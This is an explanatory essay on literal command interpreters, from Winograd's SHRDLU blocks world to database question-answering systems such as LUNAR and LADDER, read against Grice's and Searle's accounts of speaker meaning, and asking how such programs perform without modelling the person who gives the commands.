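# Literal command interpreters, from SHRDLU to semantic parsing: following instructions without modelling the instructor

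## Literal meaning, speaker's meaning and what a command interpreter does

A literal command interpreter is a program that turns the words of a command, such as "Put the red block in the box", into a formal action or query without working out why the speaker gave it. Such programs date back to the late 1960s. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT, moved toy blocks about a simulated table in response to typed instructions. Later systems answered questions from databases or steered robots. Language models now do much of the translating. These programs have learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, which also lets them turn an English request into a database query or a robot plan.

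Some writers on AI safety have proposed preventing advanced AI systems from modelling people, or from modelling them in any detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one such design a behaviorist genie. The older command interpreters carried out instructions while representing little or nothing about the person who typed them, so their history is the closest thing to a record of how such systems perform.

### From words to action

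Suppose that a user types "Put the red block in the box" to a program that controls a robot arm over a table. Parsing works out how the words group together: "put" is the verb, "the red block" is the thing to move, and "in the box" is where it should go. From this structure the program builds a logical form, an expression in a formal language that states what the sentence means. One way to write it is

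`put(the x: block(x) and red(x), inside, the y: box(y))`

or, in words, take the one thing that is both red and a block and bring it about that it lies inside the one thing that is a box. The expression does not yet pick out any object. Grounding does that, by linking the symbols to particular things in the system's world. The program searches its list of objects, finds that only the item stored as B3 is a red block and only BOX1 is a box, and puts those names in place of the descriptions. Execution then carries out the action. If a green block happens to sit on top of B3, the program needs a short plan (clear B3, then lift it), and on a real robot each step of the plan ends in commands to motors.

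A semantic parser translates the sentence into the logical form. When the system's world is a database, the logical form is usually a query in a language such as SQL, and execution means running the query. According to *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018), most published work assumes a deterministic executor that the parser can call as many times as it needs. This makes errors easier to diagnose, because the answer depends only on the query and the database. If the user gets something she did not want, either an earlier stage produced the wrong query or the query matched what she said and she wanted something else.

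Liang (2016) formalises the same process in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*. Given an utterance *x* in a context *c*, the parser produces a logical form *z*, and the executor computes the action *y* from *z* and *c*. This follows formal semantics, in which an expression such as `primes` is only a symbol until it is evaluated in a context, where it stands for 2, 3, 5 and so on. One can therefore understand the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" without calculating the answer. Liang's executor covers both grounding and execution. For robots it is useful to separate the two, since a robot can have the right logical form and still reach for the wrong cup.

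The stages are less separate in practice than this makes them look. As Liang points out, a robot's parser can give a lower score to any reading whose actions are impossible in its surroundings, such as picking up a cup when there is no cup. The program can therefore use facts about the room to choose between readings of a sentence without needing any facts about the speaker.

Some contexts contain facts about the speaker. In one of Liang's examples, "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", the context is the user's calendar, and the program must have a record of whose account it is working in to interpret "my". A model of the speaker here means anything in the running system that represents the beliefs, knowledge or goals of the person giving the instruction. A calendar is not such a model, because it lists appointments. Neither is the list of recently mentioned objects that many programs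 keep so that they can interpret "it".

### What the words mean and what the speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people mean more than they say. In *Logic and Conversation* (Grice 1975), he imagines two people discussing a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the remark about prison, the second speaker has *said* only that the friend has not been there, but may have *meant* that he is likely to give in to temptation. Grice calls this additional content an implicature, and inferring it from the words and the situation is called pragmatic inference.

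Listeners need context to work out even what a speaker has said, in Grice's strict sense. Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion on which "He is in the grip of a vice" was uttered cannot tell who "he" is, what time the sentence refers to, or whether he has a bad habit or a hand caught in a tool. A literal interpreter has to settle these questions too, and it can get them wrong even when the speaker is hinting at nothing.

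To explain how hearers get from what is said to what is meant, Grice supposes that people in conversation expect one another to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the talk requires at that point. He calls this the cooperative principle, and sorts the more specific expectations, his maxims, under four headings:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
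- **Quality:** try to say what is true; do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice framed his maxims for the exchange of information and admitted that this was too narrow, since people also talk to direct what others do. His comparisons with practical help partly fill this gap. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. Someone who is mixing a cake and needs sugar does not expect salt, or a good book. The helper is in much the same position as a command interpreter, so the maxims can guide such a program in working out what the user left out of her command, and they also set a standard for what it does in response.

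Another of Grice's cases shows the inference most clearly. A driver standing by a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was, or might be, open and had petrol to sell, so the driver concludes that the passer-by does think this. In Grice's general pattern, the hearer reasons roughly as follows: he has said one thing; I have no reason to suppose that he is not cooperating; he could not be cooperating unless he also thought some further thing; he knows that I can see this, and has done nothing to stop me from drawing the conclusion; so he means the further thing as well. Nearly every step concerns what the speaker thinks, and one concerns what the speaker thinks about the hearer, so anyone who actually went through these steps would be using a model of the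 speaker.

In Grice's theory of meaning, even a plain command involves the speaker's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone who says "Close the door" intends the hearer to recognise that she wants the door closed, and to decide to close it partly for that reason. A literal command interpreter acts on an imperative sentence because a rule connects the sentence to an action, without recognising what the speaker wants.

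Indirect requests are the usual test of whether people reason as Grice describes. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, so a program that interpreted only the words would answer "yes" without passing the salt. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, treats such cases as ones in which the speaker means what she says and also means something more. According to a summary of his account from the publisher John Benjamins, the question works as a request because anyone making a request has to assume that the hearer can comply, so a question about ability concerns one of the conditions for the request itself.

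Searle wrote out the steps by which a hearer could infer the request from the question, and conceded that nobody consciously goes through them. A London Review of Books reviewer of *Expression and Meaning*, which reprints Searle's essay, objects that this leaves unclear how the inference applies to ordinary conversation, where people simply hear a request. One reply is that hearers skip the reasoning and reach the conclusion by default once a practice is common enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes this as "standardization", a notion Bach and Harnish developed for sentences like "I order you to clean the kitchen". The same entry cites a formal model by Asher and Lascarides in which convention covers some indirect requests and others still need Gricean reasoning.

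A programmer can write a habit of speech down as a rule. For example, a rule might tell the program to treat "Can you", followed by any action it is able to perform, as a command to perform that action. Such a rule is a built-in convention, meaning a fixed rule, written by the designer or learned from examples, that encodes how people usually talk without representing this particular speaker. It will sometimes misfire. If a user only wants to know whether the arm can lift the big block, the arm will lift it anyway. Some indirect requests are also hard to capture in a rule. "You're standing on my foot", said in a crowded subway, is a demand to move, but nothing in the form of the sentence marks it as one.

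Philosophers of language disagree about how much of a speaker's meaning comes from linguistic convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lepore and Stone (2015) hold that linguistic rules govern most or perhaps all of what Grice attributed to pragmatic inference, while Recanati (2010) holds that pragmatics does more than people generally recognise. If Lepore and Stone are right, a program with no model of the speaker could in principle work out much of what speakers mean.

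### Where knowledge of people can sit

Every command interpreter that works contains some knowledge of people. This knowledge can be in rules the designer wrote, in examples the system learned from, or in a running model of the current speaker.

Liang gives a good example of a designer's rule. In a flight-booking system, the sentence "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland" should yield a logical form for flights from Boston to Portland. The sentence does not contain the word "flight" and literally reports only where the speaker is and where she would like to go. The designer knew what users of a booking system want and built that into the target language in advance. When the program runs, it treats the sentence as a request for flights because it has no other way to interpret it, not because it infers that this customer wants to fly.

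Examples do similar work through numbers. Liang describes a toy grammar in which one rule translates "largest" as the maximum of a set and another, mistaken, rule translates it as the minimum. Each rule carries a weight, and the score of a reading is the sum of the weights of the rules that produced it, counting each rule as often as the reading uses it. The parser turns the scores of the competing readings into probabilities:

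$$p(\text{reading}) = \frac{e^{\text{score}(\text{reading})}}{\sum_{\text{all readings}} e^{\text{score}}}$$

If the correct rule has weight +1, the mistaken one −1 and all others 0, the correct reading gets *e*/(*e* + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.88, and the mistaken one about 0.12. Training raises the weights of rules that lead to the right answers, so the weights come to reflect how the people who produced the training examples used the word "largest". The program applies these weights in the same way no matter who is typing.

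Learned conventions can go well beyond the meanings of single words. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) use a game in which a builder stacks coloured blocks by following instructions that sometimes leave out the colour or the number. People tend to assume that an unstated colour or size matches the last structure built, and earlier programs trained on records of such games reproduced the assumption. Three recent language models also followed it without examples or instructions on how to fill the gap. When the assumption always held for a speaker, GPT 5.1 followed it in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%.

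The same game shows what a running model of the speaker would add. Bila and colleagues give the builder two partners. "Pragmatic Pia" leaves out a detail only when the usual assumption will recover it. "Literal Lisa" leaves out details carelessly, so the assumption is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. In one version of the game, a correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder may first ask a question, which always gets a correct answer but deducts 5 points. Asking and then building correctly therefore earns 5 points. Guessing with a probability *p* of being right earns 20*p* − 10 on average, which is less than 5 whenever *p* is below three quarters. The builder should guess with Pia, for a sure 10 points, and ask with Lisa, since guessing with her loses a little over 3 points on average. No single convention gives both policies. The builder has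 to keep track of which partner is speaking and how reliably the usual assumption recovers what she leaves out, which amounts to a very small model of the speaker.

"Without modelling the instructor" means that the interpreter keeps no running model of the person giving the commands. The designer's rules and the training examples may still contain any amount of knowledge about people in general.

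### Coverage, ambiguity and purpose

Philosophers of language say that a command has a "world-to-word" direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with an example derived from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up identical, but the contents of the cart are supposed to match the wife's list, whereas the detective's list is supposed to match the cart. A command is satisfied exactly when someone makes the world conform to it. This gives a literal interpreter a clear standard of success, but a program can meet that standard and still disappoint the person who gave the command.

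A coverage failure occurs when the system lacks a word, grammatical rule or concept that the command requires. If a user types "Put the crimson block in the box" and the program's dictionary contains "red" but not "crimson", nothing moves. Adding "crimson" to the dictionary fixes the problem. These failures are easy to spot in programs with hand-written rules, which usually stop and report the unknown word. They can be harder to spot in a learned parser that always returns its best-scoring reading, because the user then gets a wrong action and no error message.

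In an ambiguity failure, the system chooses the wrong one of several literal readings. "Put the green block behind the box on the shelf" can mean that the green block now behind the box should go on the shelf, or that the green block should go behind the box that is already on the shelf. If the shelf is empty, a program can rule out the second reading by checking the scene, without knowing anything about the speaker. If there is one box on the shelf and another on the table with a green block behind it, both readings may be possible, and the program has to follow a convention, guess what the user is trying to do, or ask.

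In a purpose failure, the system carries out a correct literal reading of the instruction but does not do what the speaker wanted. For example, one instruction in the block-building game asks for three green blocks in a stack and then for "a yellow stack" to the right of it. A program that stacks two yellow blocks has followed the instruction literally, but the speaker wanted three, to match the green stack. The program could have avoided this without a model of the speaker, either by following a fixed rule to copy the height of the last stack or by asking "How high?", so a purpose failure is not always evidence that the program needed such a model. The fixed rule fails only with a partner like Lisa, and even then a program that asked about every missing detail would get the stack right, though it would have to ask a great many questions.

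## SHRDLU and the blocks world, 1968–1974

*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) describes three programs that could respond sensibly to typed English by the mid-1960s because each handled only a small part of the language. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra word problems by turning whole phrases into variables, so once "the number of customers Tom gets" was a variable, the program could not connect it with a later question about how many people buy things from Tom. Bertram Raphael's SIR could work out that a nostril is part of a professor from typed facts about noses, persons and teachers, but it accepted only ten or twelve sentence patterns. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting phrases and repeating them in its replies, so it would answer "I am therefore I think" with "How long have you been therefore you think". Winograd concluded that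 a good reply is weak evidence of understanding, since a special-purpose trick may have produced it, and that one has to look at how the program produced the reply.

Winograd wrote SHRDLU between 1968 and 1970 as his doctoral project. A screen showed the user a simulated arm above a table with blocks, pyramids and a box. SHRDLU took commands, answered questions and accepted new facts, all in one conversation. It needed 10 or 15 seconds for an average sentence, according to his chapter *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973). His dissertation, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), opens with the hope that people will one day instruct computers as they instruct a secretary or a research assistant, and that the computer will ask for more information when an instruction is unclear.

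SHRDLU consisted of a grammar, a dictionary, a database of facts about the table, procedures for achieving goals, and simpler routines for printing replies.

### Facts and goals

SHRDLU's description of the scene was a list of short statements, each made up of a relation and the things it relates:

```
(IS B1 BLOCK)
(COLOR-OF B1 RED)
(AT B1 (LOCATION 100 100 0))
(IS B2 PYRAMID)
(SUPPORT B1 B2)
```

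B1 and B2 name particular objects, and the last line records that the pyramid B2 stands on the block B1. The list gave every object's shape, size, colour and location, so the program could contradict its user. When the user typed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box at an earlier moment, the program replied that there had been only four and listed them.

Winograd wrote the procedures for changing the scene in Micro-Planner, a language in which a program states a goal and satisfies it by setting up further goals. To clear the top of an object X, the procedure CLEARTOP checks whether X supports some object Y. If it does, CLEARTOP sets the goal GET-RID-OF Y and checks again. When nothing remains on X, it adds a statement to the database that X is clear. GRASP has more cases. It fails if X is not something the hand can lift, and succeeds at once if the hand already holds X.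 If the hand holds something else, GRASP has to get rid of that object first. Winograd prints the goals that are active when the program must grasp B1 while it is holding B2:

```
(GRASP B1)
  (GET-RID-OF B2)
    (PUTON B2 TABLE1)
      (PUT B2 (453 201 0))
        (MOVEHAND (553 301 100))
```

GET-RID-OF tries to put B2 on the table. PUTON looks for an empty spot there, PUT works out where the hand has to go for B2 to land on that spot, and MOVEHAND sends it there. (The two sets of coordinates differ by 100 in each direction, presumably because the hand holds an object by the centre of its top and the location refers to a corner.)

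These procedures explain the first thing that happens in the published dialogue. The user types "Pick up a big red block" when a green block is standing on the red one. The arm finds a space for the green block, moves it there and then lifts the red one, although the user never mentioned a green block. A human helper would also have filled in this step. The program could do so using only facts about the table, because the arm has to clear a block before lifting it, whoever wants it lifted. CLEARTOP also does not check whether the user wants the green block to stay where it is.

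SHRDLU kept parts of this tree of goals in memory and answered "why" questions by reading off the goal one level up. At one point the user asks when the program picked up the green pyramid, and then asks why several times in a row. The answers go from getting rid of the pyramid to cleaning off the red cube, then to putting that cube on a large green one, then to building the stack. The last answer is "because you asked me to", since the tree has no entry above the user's command. A person working the arm might have had some idea of what the stack was for, but the program had no way to represent such an idea.

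### From a phrase to a program

The dictionary and the grammar turned each sentence into a Micro-Planner program, which the computer then ran. This program is the sentence's logical form, and running it links the descriptions to objects on the table. The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" becomes the following, in a slightly simplified notation that Winograd used for publication (the explanations after the semicolons are not his):

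```
(GOAL (IS ?X1 BLOCK))         ; choose some block
(GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED))     ; make sure it is red
(GOAL (EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1))  ; make sure its sides are equal
(GOAL (IS ?X2 PYRAMID))       ; choose some pyramid
(GOAL (SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2))      ; make sure the first holds up the second
```

`?X1` and `?X2` are variables, and Micro-Planner runs the goals from top to bottom. Suppose the table holds a green block B1, a long red block B2 and a red cube B3. Pyramid P1 stands on the table and pyramid P2 stands on B3. The first line picks B1 as a candidate for `?X1`, and the second line fails because B1 is green. Micro-Planner automatically backs up to the last choice and tries B2, which passes the second line but fails the third because its sides are not equal. B3 passes all three. The fourth line then picks P1, and the fifth fails because B3 does not support P1. The program backs up only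 to the choice of pyramid, tries P2 and succeeds. If `?X1` already has a value, the same five lines test whether that object fits the description.

Phrases with numbers and quantifiers work in a similar way. For "which supports three pyramids", the program must find three suitable values of `?X2`. For "which supports every pyramid", it searches for a pyramid that `?X1` does not support, and the description fits if the search finds none. On a table with no pyramids, every object would therefore count as supporting every pyramid, which is logically valid but not how almost anyone would talk.

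Word definitions are programs too. The definition of "cube" adds two of the lines above, the one for a block and the one for equal sides. "Contain" has two definitions, and the program chooses between them by checking the nouns' category labels. A box is a container, so "the box contains a cube" means the cube is inside it. A stack is a construction, so "the stack contains a cube" means the cube is part of it. The definition of "pick up" checks whether its object is singular or plural. "Pick up the big red block" makes the arm grasp the block and raise it, while "Pick up all of your toys" makes it pack everything into the box. The word "one" triggers a search through the earlier conversation, with rules for how much of the earlier phrase to carry over. In "a big red block and a little one", "one" means "red block".

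All of these conventions are built in. Someone who tells a child to pick up his toys wants him to put them away, and Winograd wrote this fact about people into the entry for "pick up".

### Parsing against the scene

Winograd wrote his grammar as a set of programs, while most linguists stated theirs as lists of rules. He designed a language called PROGRAMMAR for the purpose. The program for a sentence calls one program for noun groups and another for verb phrases, and these may call others. The noun-group program works through a fixed series of slots: a determiner such as "the", an ordinal, a number, adjectives, nouns that act as classifiers, the main noun, and qualifying phrases such as "which you can find". Most of the slots can be empty. "And" has its own program, which makes the parser look for another unit of the same kind as the one it has just completed.

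A grammar in this form can stop partway through a sentence to consult the dictionary and the database. Winograd illustrates this with "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The sentence can mean that the blue pyramid which is now on the block should go into the box, or that the blue pyramid should go onto the block which is in the box. Earlier in the dialogue the program had reported that the box contained a blue pyramid and a blue block, and that the pyramid was resting on the box itself. The program then handled the sentence roughly as follows:

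1. The parser takes "put" as the verb of a command and looks for a noun group that identifies the thing to put somewhere.
2. The noun-group program proposes "the blue pyramid on the block".
3. Before parsing any further, the semantic routines turn this phrase into a search. Because the phrase begins with "the", which calls for a particular object, they run the search on the database immediately.
4. The search finds no blue pyramid standing on a block. The parser gives up this noun group and settles for "the blue pyramid", which matches one object.
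5. The parser now reads "on the block in the box" as a single phrase that gives the destination.
6. The finished command sets the goal of putting that pyramid on that block. The arm carries it out, and the program prints "OK".

The pyramid's position determined which reading the program chose at step 4, and the user's reason for moving it played no part. This worked because only one of the readings fitted the scene. If the blue pyramid had been standing on a block outside the box, and the user had just mentioned that block, the search at step 3 would have succeeded, and nothing in the procedure Winograd describes would have sent the parser back to try the other reading. A user who wanted the pyramid on top of the block in the box would have seen the arm put it somewhere else in the box, followed by the same "OK". The program could not have detected this ambiguity failure.

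### Unclear and indirect commands

SHRDLU's response to an unclear phrase depended on which word made it unclear. It answered "Grasp the pyramid" with "I don't understand which pyramid you mean", because there were three pyramids and none stood out. Three sentences later the user asked what "the pyramid" was supported by, and the program answered because its previous reply had mentioned a pyramid. SHRDLU therefore accepted "the" only when a single object matched or one was prominent in the recent conversation. A user who would have been happy with any of the three pyramids still had to rephrase the command.

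The program guessed what ambiguous pronouns referred to and printed its guesses. At one point the user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding "and put it into the box". The second "it" could refer to either block. The program used rules about the structure of conversation to choose the taller one, printed this interpretation, and went ahead.

In another case, the user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, and the program asked whether "on top of" meant directly on the surface or anywhere above it. Winograd had stored the wording of both options in the dictionary under "on". The same phrase had caused no difficulty one sentence earlier, in "Put the littlest pyramid on top of it", because the context made its meaning clear. A clarifying question like this lets a program recover the user's meaning without any theory of the user, provided that the program's rules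 detect the ambiguity.

When a phrase used "a", SHRDLU chose the object. When the user asked for a stack that included "either a green cube or a pyramid", it took the green cube that had nothing on it.

That request began with "Will you please stack up", so it was grammatically a question. Winograd's note on the dialogue explains that the program executes a command even when it looks like a question. His lectures do not include SHRDLU's rule for this, but they describe the kind of rule that any language-understanding program would need: if a sentence is grammatically a question but concerns an event the hearer could bring about in the immediate future, it may be a request. This is a built-in convention, like a rule for "Can you".

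SHRDLU treated some questions about ability as real questions. When the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, it printed "no", because its dictionary marks "table" as inanimate and "pick up" requires an animate subject. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, the program searched the scene for an example, found none and printed "I don't know". The user then told it to stack up two pyramids. It tried, failed and printed "I can't". The procedures that moved the arm already contained the program's limits, but the question-answering routines could not inspect those procedures.

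A few of the printed replies give information that the question did not literally ask for. For example, the program answered "Is it supported?" with "Yes, by the table". Winograd had written rules about what else a person asking a given question is likely to find relevant. These rules implemented a small part of Grice's maxim of quantity.

The dialogue also contains a coverage failure and its repair. The user begins to type a question about a "steeple", and the program interrupts at that word to report that it does not know it. The user then defines a steeple as a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid. From this one definition the program can check whether there are any steeples on the table, and it can also build one when the user tells it to. (A much later blocks program called SHRDLURN goes further and learns its user's whole vocabulary during the session.)

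### What the program took for granted about its user

SHRDLU made few assumptions about the person at the terminal, but Winograd identifies two. The program assumed that people ask questions to get information they do not already have. It also had what he calls a very primitive model of what information the user has, based on what the user has typed so far.

When a question had several possible interpretations, SHRDLU could check whether the user's earlier sentences already contained the answer under one of them. If they did, it rejected that interpretation. Suppose a user types "Find the red cube and put a pyramid on it", and then "What colour is it?" If "it" meant the cube, the user would be asking for a colour he had just typed, so the question must be about the pyramid.

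The assumption that questioners want to learn something is a built-in convention, since it applies equally to every user. But the program also treats its record of what the current user has said as a record of what he knows, which makes that record a model of the speaker, though an extremely small one. Winograd describes using the record to interpret questions and mentions nothing similar for commands. When SHRDLU moved a block, it used no estimate of what the user knew, believed or wanted beyond the command itself.

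The program could also store facts its user told it about himself. In the published dialogue, the user says that the blue pyramid is his, and that he owns all blocks which are not red but nothing which supports a pyramid. The program later deduces that he does not own the box, which has a pyramid in it. In the preface to Winograd's dissertation, the sample sentence uses "like" where the dialogue uses "own". A list of what someone likes comes close to representing his goals, but Winograd presents such sentences as material for later deductions and gives no example in which they change how the arm carries out a command.

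In lectures in Tokyo in March 1974, Winograd said he would now do many things in the program very differently. He listed some specific gaps. The program could not handle hypothetical statements, and it accepted only a few kinds of new information. He regarded two shortcomings as basic. First, SHRDLU always started from grammar and used meaning as a check, while people move freely between the two and can get a clear picture from the bare list "skid, crash, hospital". Second, the program did not deal with all the implications of treating language as "a process of communication between two intelligent people". He had already published both criticisms, in nearly the same words, in his 1973 chapter.

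He explains the second with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". Either the bottle or the table could have broken, and rules like SHRDLU's slightly favour the bottle. If the speaker has just asked where the tool box is, the table must have broken, since nothing in a tool box will mend a bottle. If he has asked for the furniture polish instead, it was the bottle, because it makes sense to polish a table after spilling Coke on it but not after breaking it. The hearer assumes that the speaker mentioned the accident to explain why he wants the tools or the polish, and chooses the meaning of "it" that fits this explanation.

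Winograd then considers another possibility, that the speaker broke the table, repaired it, and now wants the polish to cover up the marks. Hearers do not usually think of this, he says, because a speaker who meant it would almost surely have mentioned the repair so that the listener could follow. This is the kind of reasoning Grice described.

This example differs from the one with the blue pyramid because inspecting the scene in advance would not help. The sentence reports what happened, and the hearer may be in another room. It is less clear that the hearer needs a model of this particular speaker. A program could get both cases right with a fixed rule that anyone who asks for a tool is about to use it, plus facts about what tool boxes and polish are good for. Winograd divides the required knowledge between what is reasonable in the world and what a person is likely to say. He objects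 that such rules only approximate the real process. For instance, SHRDLU's pronoun rules favoured the topic of the previous sentence because people tend to go on talking about the same thing. A rule like that works as long as the speaker behaves as usual, but the ordinary expectations about what is plausible no longer hold if he begins with "I just had the craziest dream".

### How it behaved outside the published dialogue

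Most of what people know about SHRDLU comes from one conversation of 44 typed lines, which Winograd printed in several places with his own annotations. The 1973 chapter states that the dialogue uses no patterns included specially for it, and the general design of the grammar supports this. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd says that he had worked through the dialogue very carefully, line by line, and that a question outside it had some chance of getting an answer if it was reasonably close in form and content to one in it. He adds that nobody had tried to get the program to the point where someone else could use it to move blocks, because the pressure at the time was for something one could demonstrate. The two accounts are compatible, since a general grammar can still have errors wherever its author has not tested it.

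Other people's memories conflict. *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page about attempts to get the program running again, collects several of them:

- Henry Baker, who saw it running at MIT, recalled that it crashed "a lot".
- Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, said that the original version "ran like a top and never broke". He called the version that he and others rewrote in about 1972 or 1973 "utterly robust".
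- Vaughan Pratt could not get sensible responses from it at MIT, and thought that by 1974 it had suffered serious software rot. Gerald Sussman told him that it had worked when Winograd demonstrated it.

McDonald's account partly explains the disagreement. In the rush before his thesis defence, Winograd had patched the assembled code directly and never copied the changes back into the source, so the group kept the original program image and ran that. The MIT operating system it ran on kept changing, and one of the last times they used the image, it displayed only a couple of lines. Baker, McDonald and Pratt may well have been describing different versions in different years. "Robust" may also mean only that the program did not crash, which would be little indication of how many new sentences it understood.

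None of these recollections includes a count of successes and failures on sentences Winograd had not seen. McDonald believed the group had sent out at least a couple of dozen copies, so other people must have typed their own sentences, but he does not say how well SHRDLU handled them. Winograd did say in his lectures that the computer systems of the time were generally brittle, meaning that an input that almost matched what the program expected could make it fail completely.

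Modern copies are of limited help. By 1994 Winograd knew of no running version, according to a message quoted in Baker's *working version of shrdlu* (1994). Students at the University of Missouri-Rolla converted the code to a current form of Lisp around 2000, and their version handles many of the original sentences and many reasonable variations. The notes to milesd's *SHRDLU*, an online copy of this conversion, show it correctly listing the blocks on the table in answer to a question not in the published dialogue. But *SHRDLU resurrection* reports that the converted program crashes easily and cannot reproduce the whole conversation. It accepts the long stacking command only if the user leaves out "will you please", and even then it stacks two blocks instead of three. It is hard to tell which of these faults were in Winograd's program and which came from the conversion.

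### The objection to toy worlds

Winograd had criticised STUDENT and ELIZA for achieving impressive results by severely restricting what they were meant to understand, and others soon made the same complaint about SHRDLU. Yorick Wilks, who worked on machine translation, argued in a 1974 survey of language programs that Winograd's treatment of meaning depended too closely on the simple world of blocks to extend to a larger one. He doubted that Winograd's rules could represent the other senses of "block", such as an obstruction or a mental inhibition, or pick the right one in context. SHRDLU could store several senses for a word, as the entry for "contain" shows, and it chose between them by checking what kinds of object the sentence mentioned. Wilks's doubt that this would work for sentences like "He has a block about it" is understandable.

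The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more sweeping objection in the late 1970s, arguing that a micro-world like Winograd's is an isolated domain rather than a small piece of the everyday world. If he was right, researchers could build and join any number of such domains without getting any closer to what ordinary speakers understand.

Winograd defended the blocks world on the grounds that he could give a program deep knowledge of a small subject. Understanding even simple sentences takes facts that neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies. In one of his examples, Sam and Bill hoped to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". The reader knows who "they" are only because the person who invites usually pays. His dissertation has a pair of sentences about city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one case because "they" feared violence and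 in the other because "they" advocated revolution. Grammar doesn't show who "they" are in either sentence. In 1970 nobody could give a program all the knowledge of this kind that a newspaper reader has. Winograd could supply nearly all the knowledge needed for a table of blocks, and then study how knowledge of the subject, grammar and the earlier conversation work together. He also wrote that the language programs did not depend on the blocks, and that people had already adapted them to other uses.

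The defence is convincing about method, because many of SHRDLU's techniques, such as checking a half-parsed phrase against the database or working out what "one" refers to, do not depend on anything peculiar to blocks. It gives much less reason to think that adding more knowledge of the same kind would produce a program that could read a newspaper. Winograd lost confidence that it would. In answers from 2004 on *SHRDLU resurrection*, he wrote that the limits he met in trying to extend SHRDLU beyond micro-worlds had opened the way to the philosophical views he later developed with Fernando Flores.

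Users in the blocks world also have no purposes beyond arranging the blocks, a limitation that neither Wilks's example nor Dreyfus's argument depends on. The person in the dialogue doesn't need the requested stack for anything, so any stack that matches the words is good enough, and it doesn't matter where the arm puts a pyramid that was in the way. Purpose failures therefore had almost no chance to occur, and their absence from the dialogue is not evidence that a literal interpreter avoids them. Winograd had to go outside the blocks world, to a household accident, to find a sentence whose interpretation depended on what the speaker was trying to do. During the same years, William Woods was building LUNAR to answer geologists' questions about moon rocks, and the geologists presumably had a further use for the answers.

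## English questions to databases, 1970–1995

Woods developed LUNAR between 1967 and 1972 so that geologists could question NASA's records of the moon rocks without going through a programmer. The records listed where astronauts had found each sample, its composition and the research on it. Winograd quotes some exchanges in his 1974 lectures. LUNAR might reply "5" to "How many breccias contain olivine?" and then list the catalogue numbers of those five samples when asked "What are they?" It gave the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks as 8.45569 percent.

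The designer of a database, like the designer of a blocks world, can list in advance nearly everything it holds, and so nearly everything a sensible question can be about. But database users needed the answers for their work, and some of the groups that built these interfaces counted how often users got an answer.

### Four ways to translate a question

The simplest method uses no grammar. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) illustrates it with a rule that looks for the word "capital" followed later by the name of a country, and prints that country's capital. The rule handles both "What is the capital of Italy?" and "Could you please tell me what is the capital of Italy?" But the method can fail unpredictably. When a user of one such program typed "titles of employees in los angeles", the program listed the state where each employee worked,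 because it interpreted "in" as the postal code for Indiana.

LUNAR analysed the whole sentence. Its grammar was a transition network, a set of points joined by paths. Each point stands for a stage in a phrase, and each path is labelled with what the program must find before it can move to the next point. The network for a noun phrase has a path for a determiner and then one for a noun, so "which rock" takes the program from one end to the other. A path can also be labelled with the name of a whole network. The sentence network begins with a path labelled "noun phrase", which the program can cross only after getting through the noun-phrase network. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another path.

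A second set of rules turned the resulting structure into a small program. In the simplified version that Androutsopoulos and colleagues give, "which rock contains magnesium" becomes

```
(for_every X (is_rock X)
   (contains X magnesium) ;
   (printout X))
```

In "which rock contains magnesium", the word "which" supplies `for_every X`, "rock" supplies the test `(is_rock X)`, and the verb phrase supplies `(contains X magnesium)`. The rule for a complete sentence adds the instruction to print. The resulting program goes through the rocks one at a time, tests each for magnesium and prints those that pass. Apart from its vocabulary, the survey's sample grammar contains nothing about geology, so it also accepts the nonsensical question "which rock contains light".

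LADDER, which a group at SRI in California described in 1978, answered questions about US Navy ships. Its grammar used categories from its own subject in place of nouns and verb phrases. A grammar of this type for the moon rocks might include these rules:

```
Specimen_question → Specimen Contains_info
Specimen          → "which rock" | "which specimen"
Contains_info     → "contains" Substance
Substance         → "magnesium" | "calcium"
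```

"Which rock contains light" is now impossible, because light is not a substance. The categories also point to the right part of the database. A `Specimen_question` directs the program to the tables about specimens, and the `Contains_info` part tells it which table to search and what to look for there. In SQL the result would be roughly

`SELECT specimen FROM contains_info WHERE substance = 'magnesium'`

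LIFER, the toolkit the group used to build LADDER, also relied on such a grammar to interpret fragments and correct spelling. Suppose the user asks "which rock contains magnesium" and then types only "calcium". The fragment does not parse as a question, so LIFER compares it with the previous question, finds that "calcium" and "magnesium" both belong to `Substance`, and replaces "magnesium" with "calcium". If the user types "magnesum", parsing stops where the grammar allows only two words, so the program has to compare the misspelling with those two instead of with its whole dictionary. Neither technique uses any information about the user beyond the last thing he typed.

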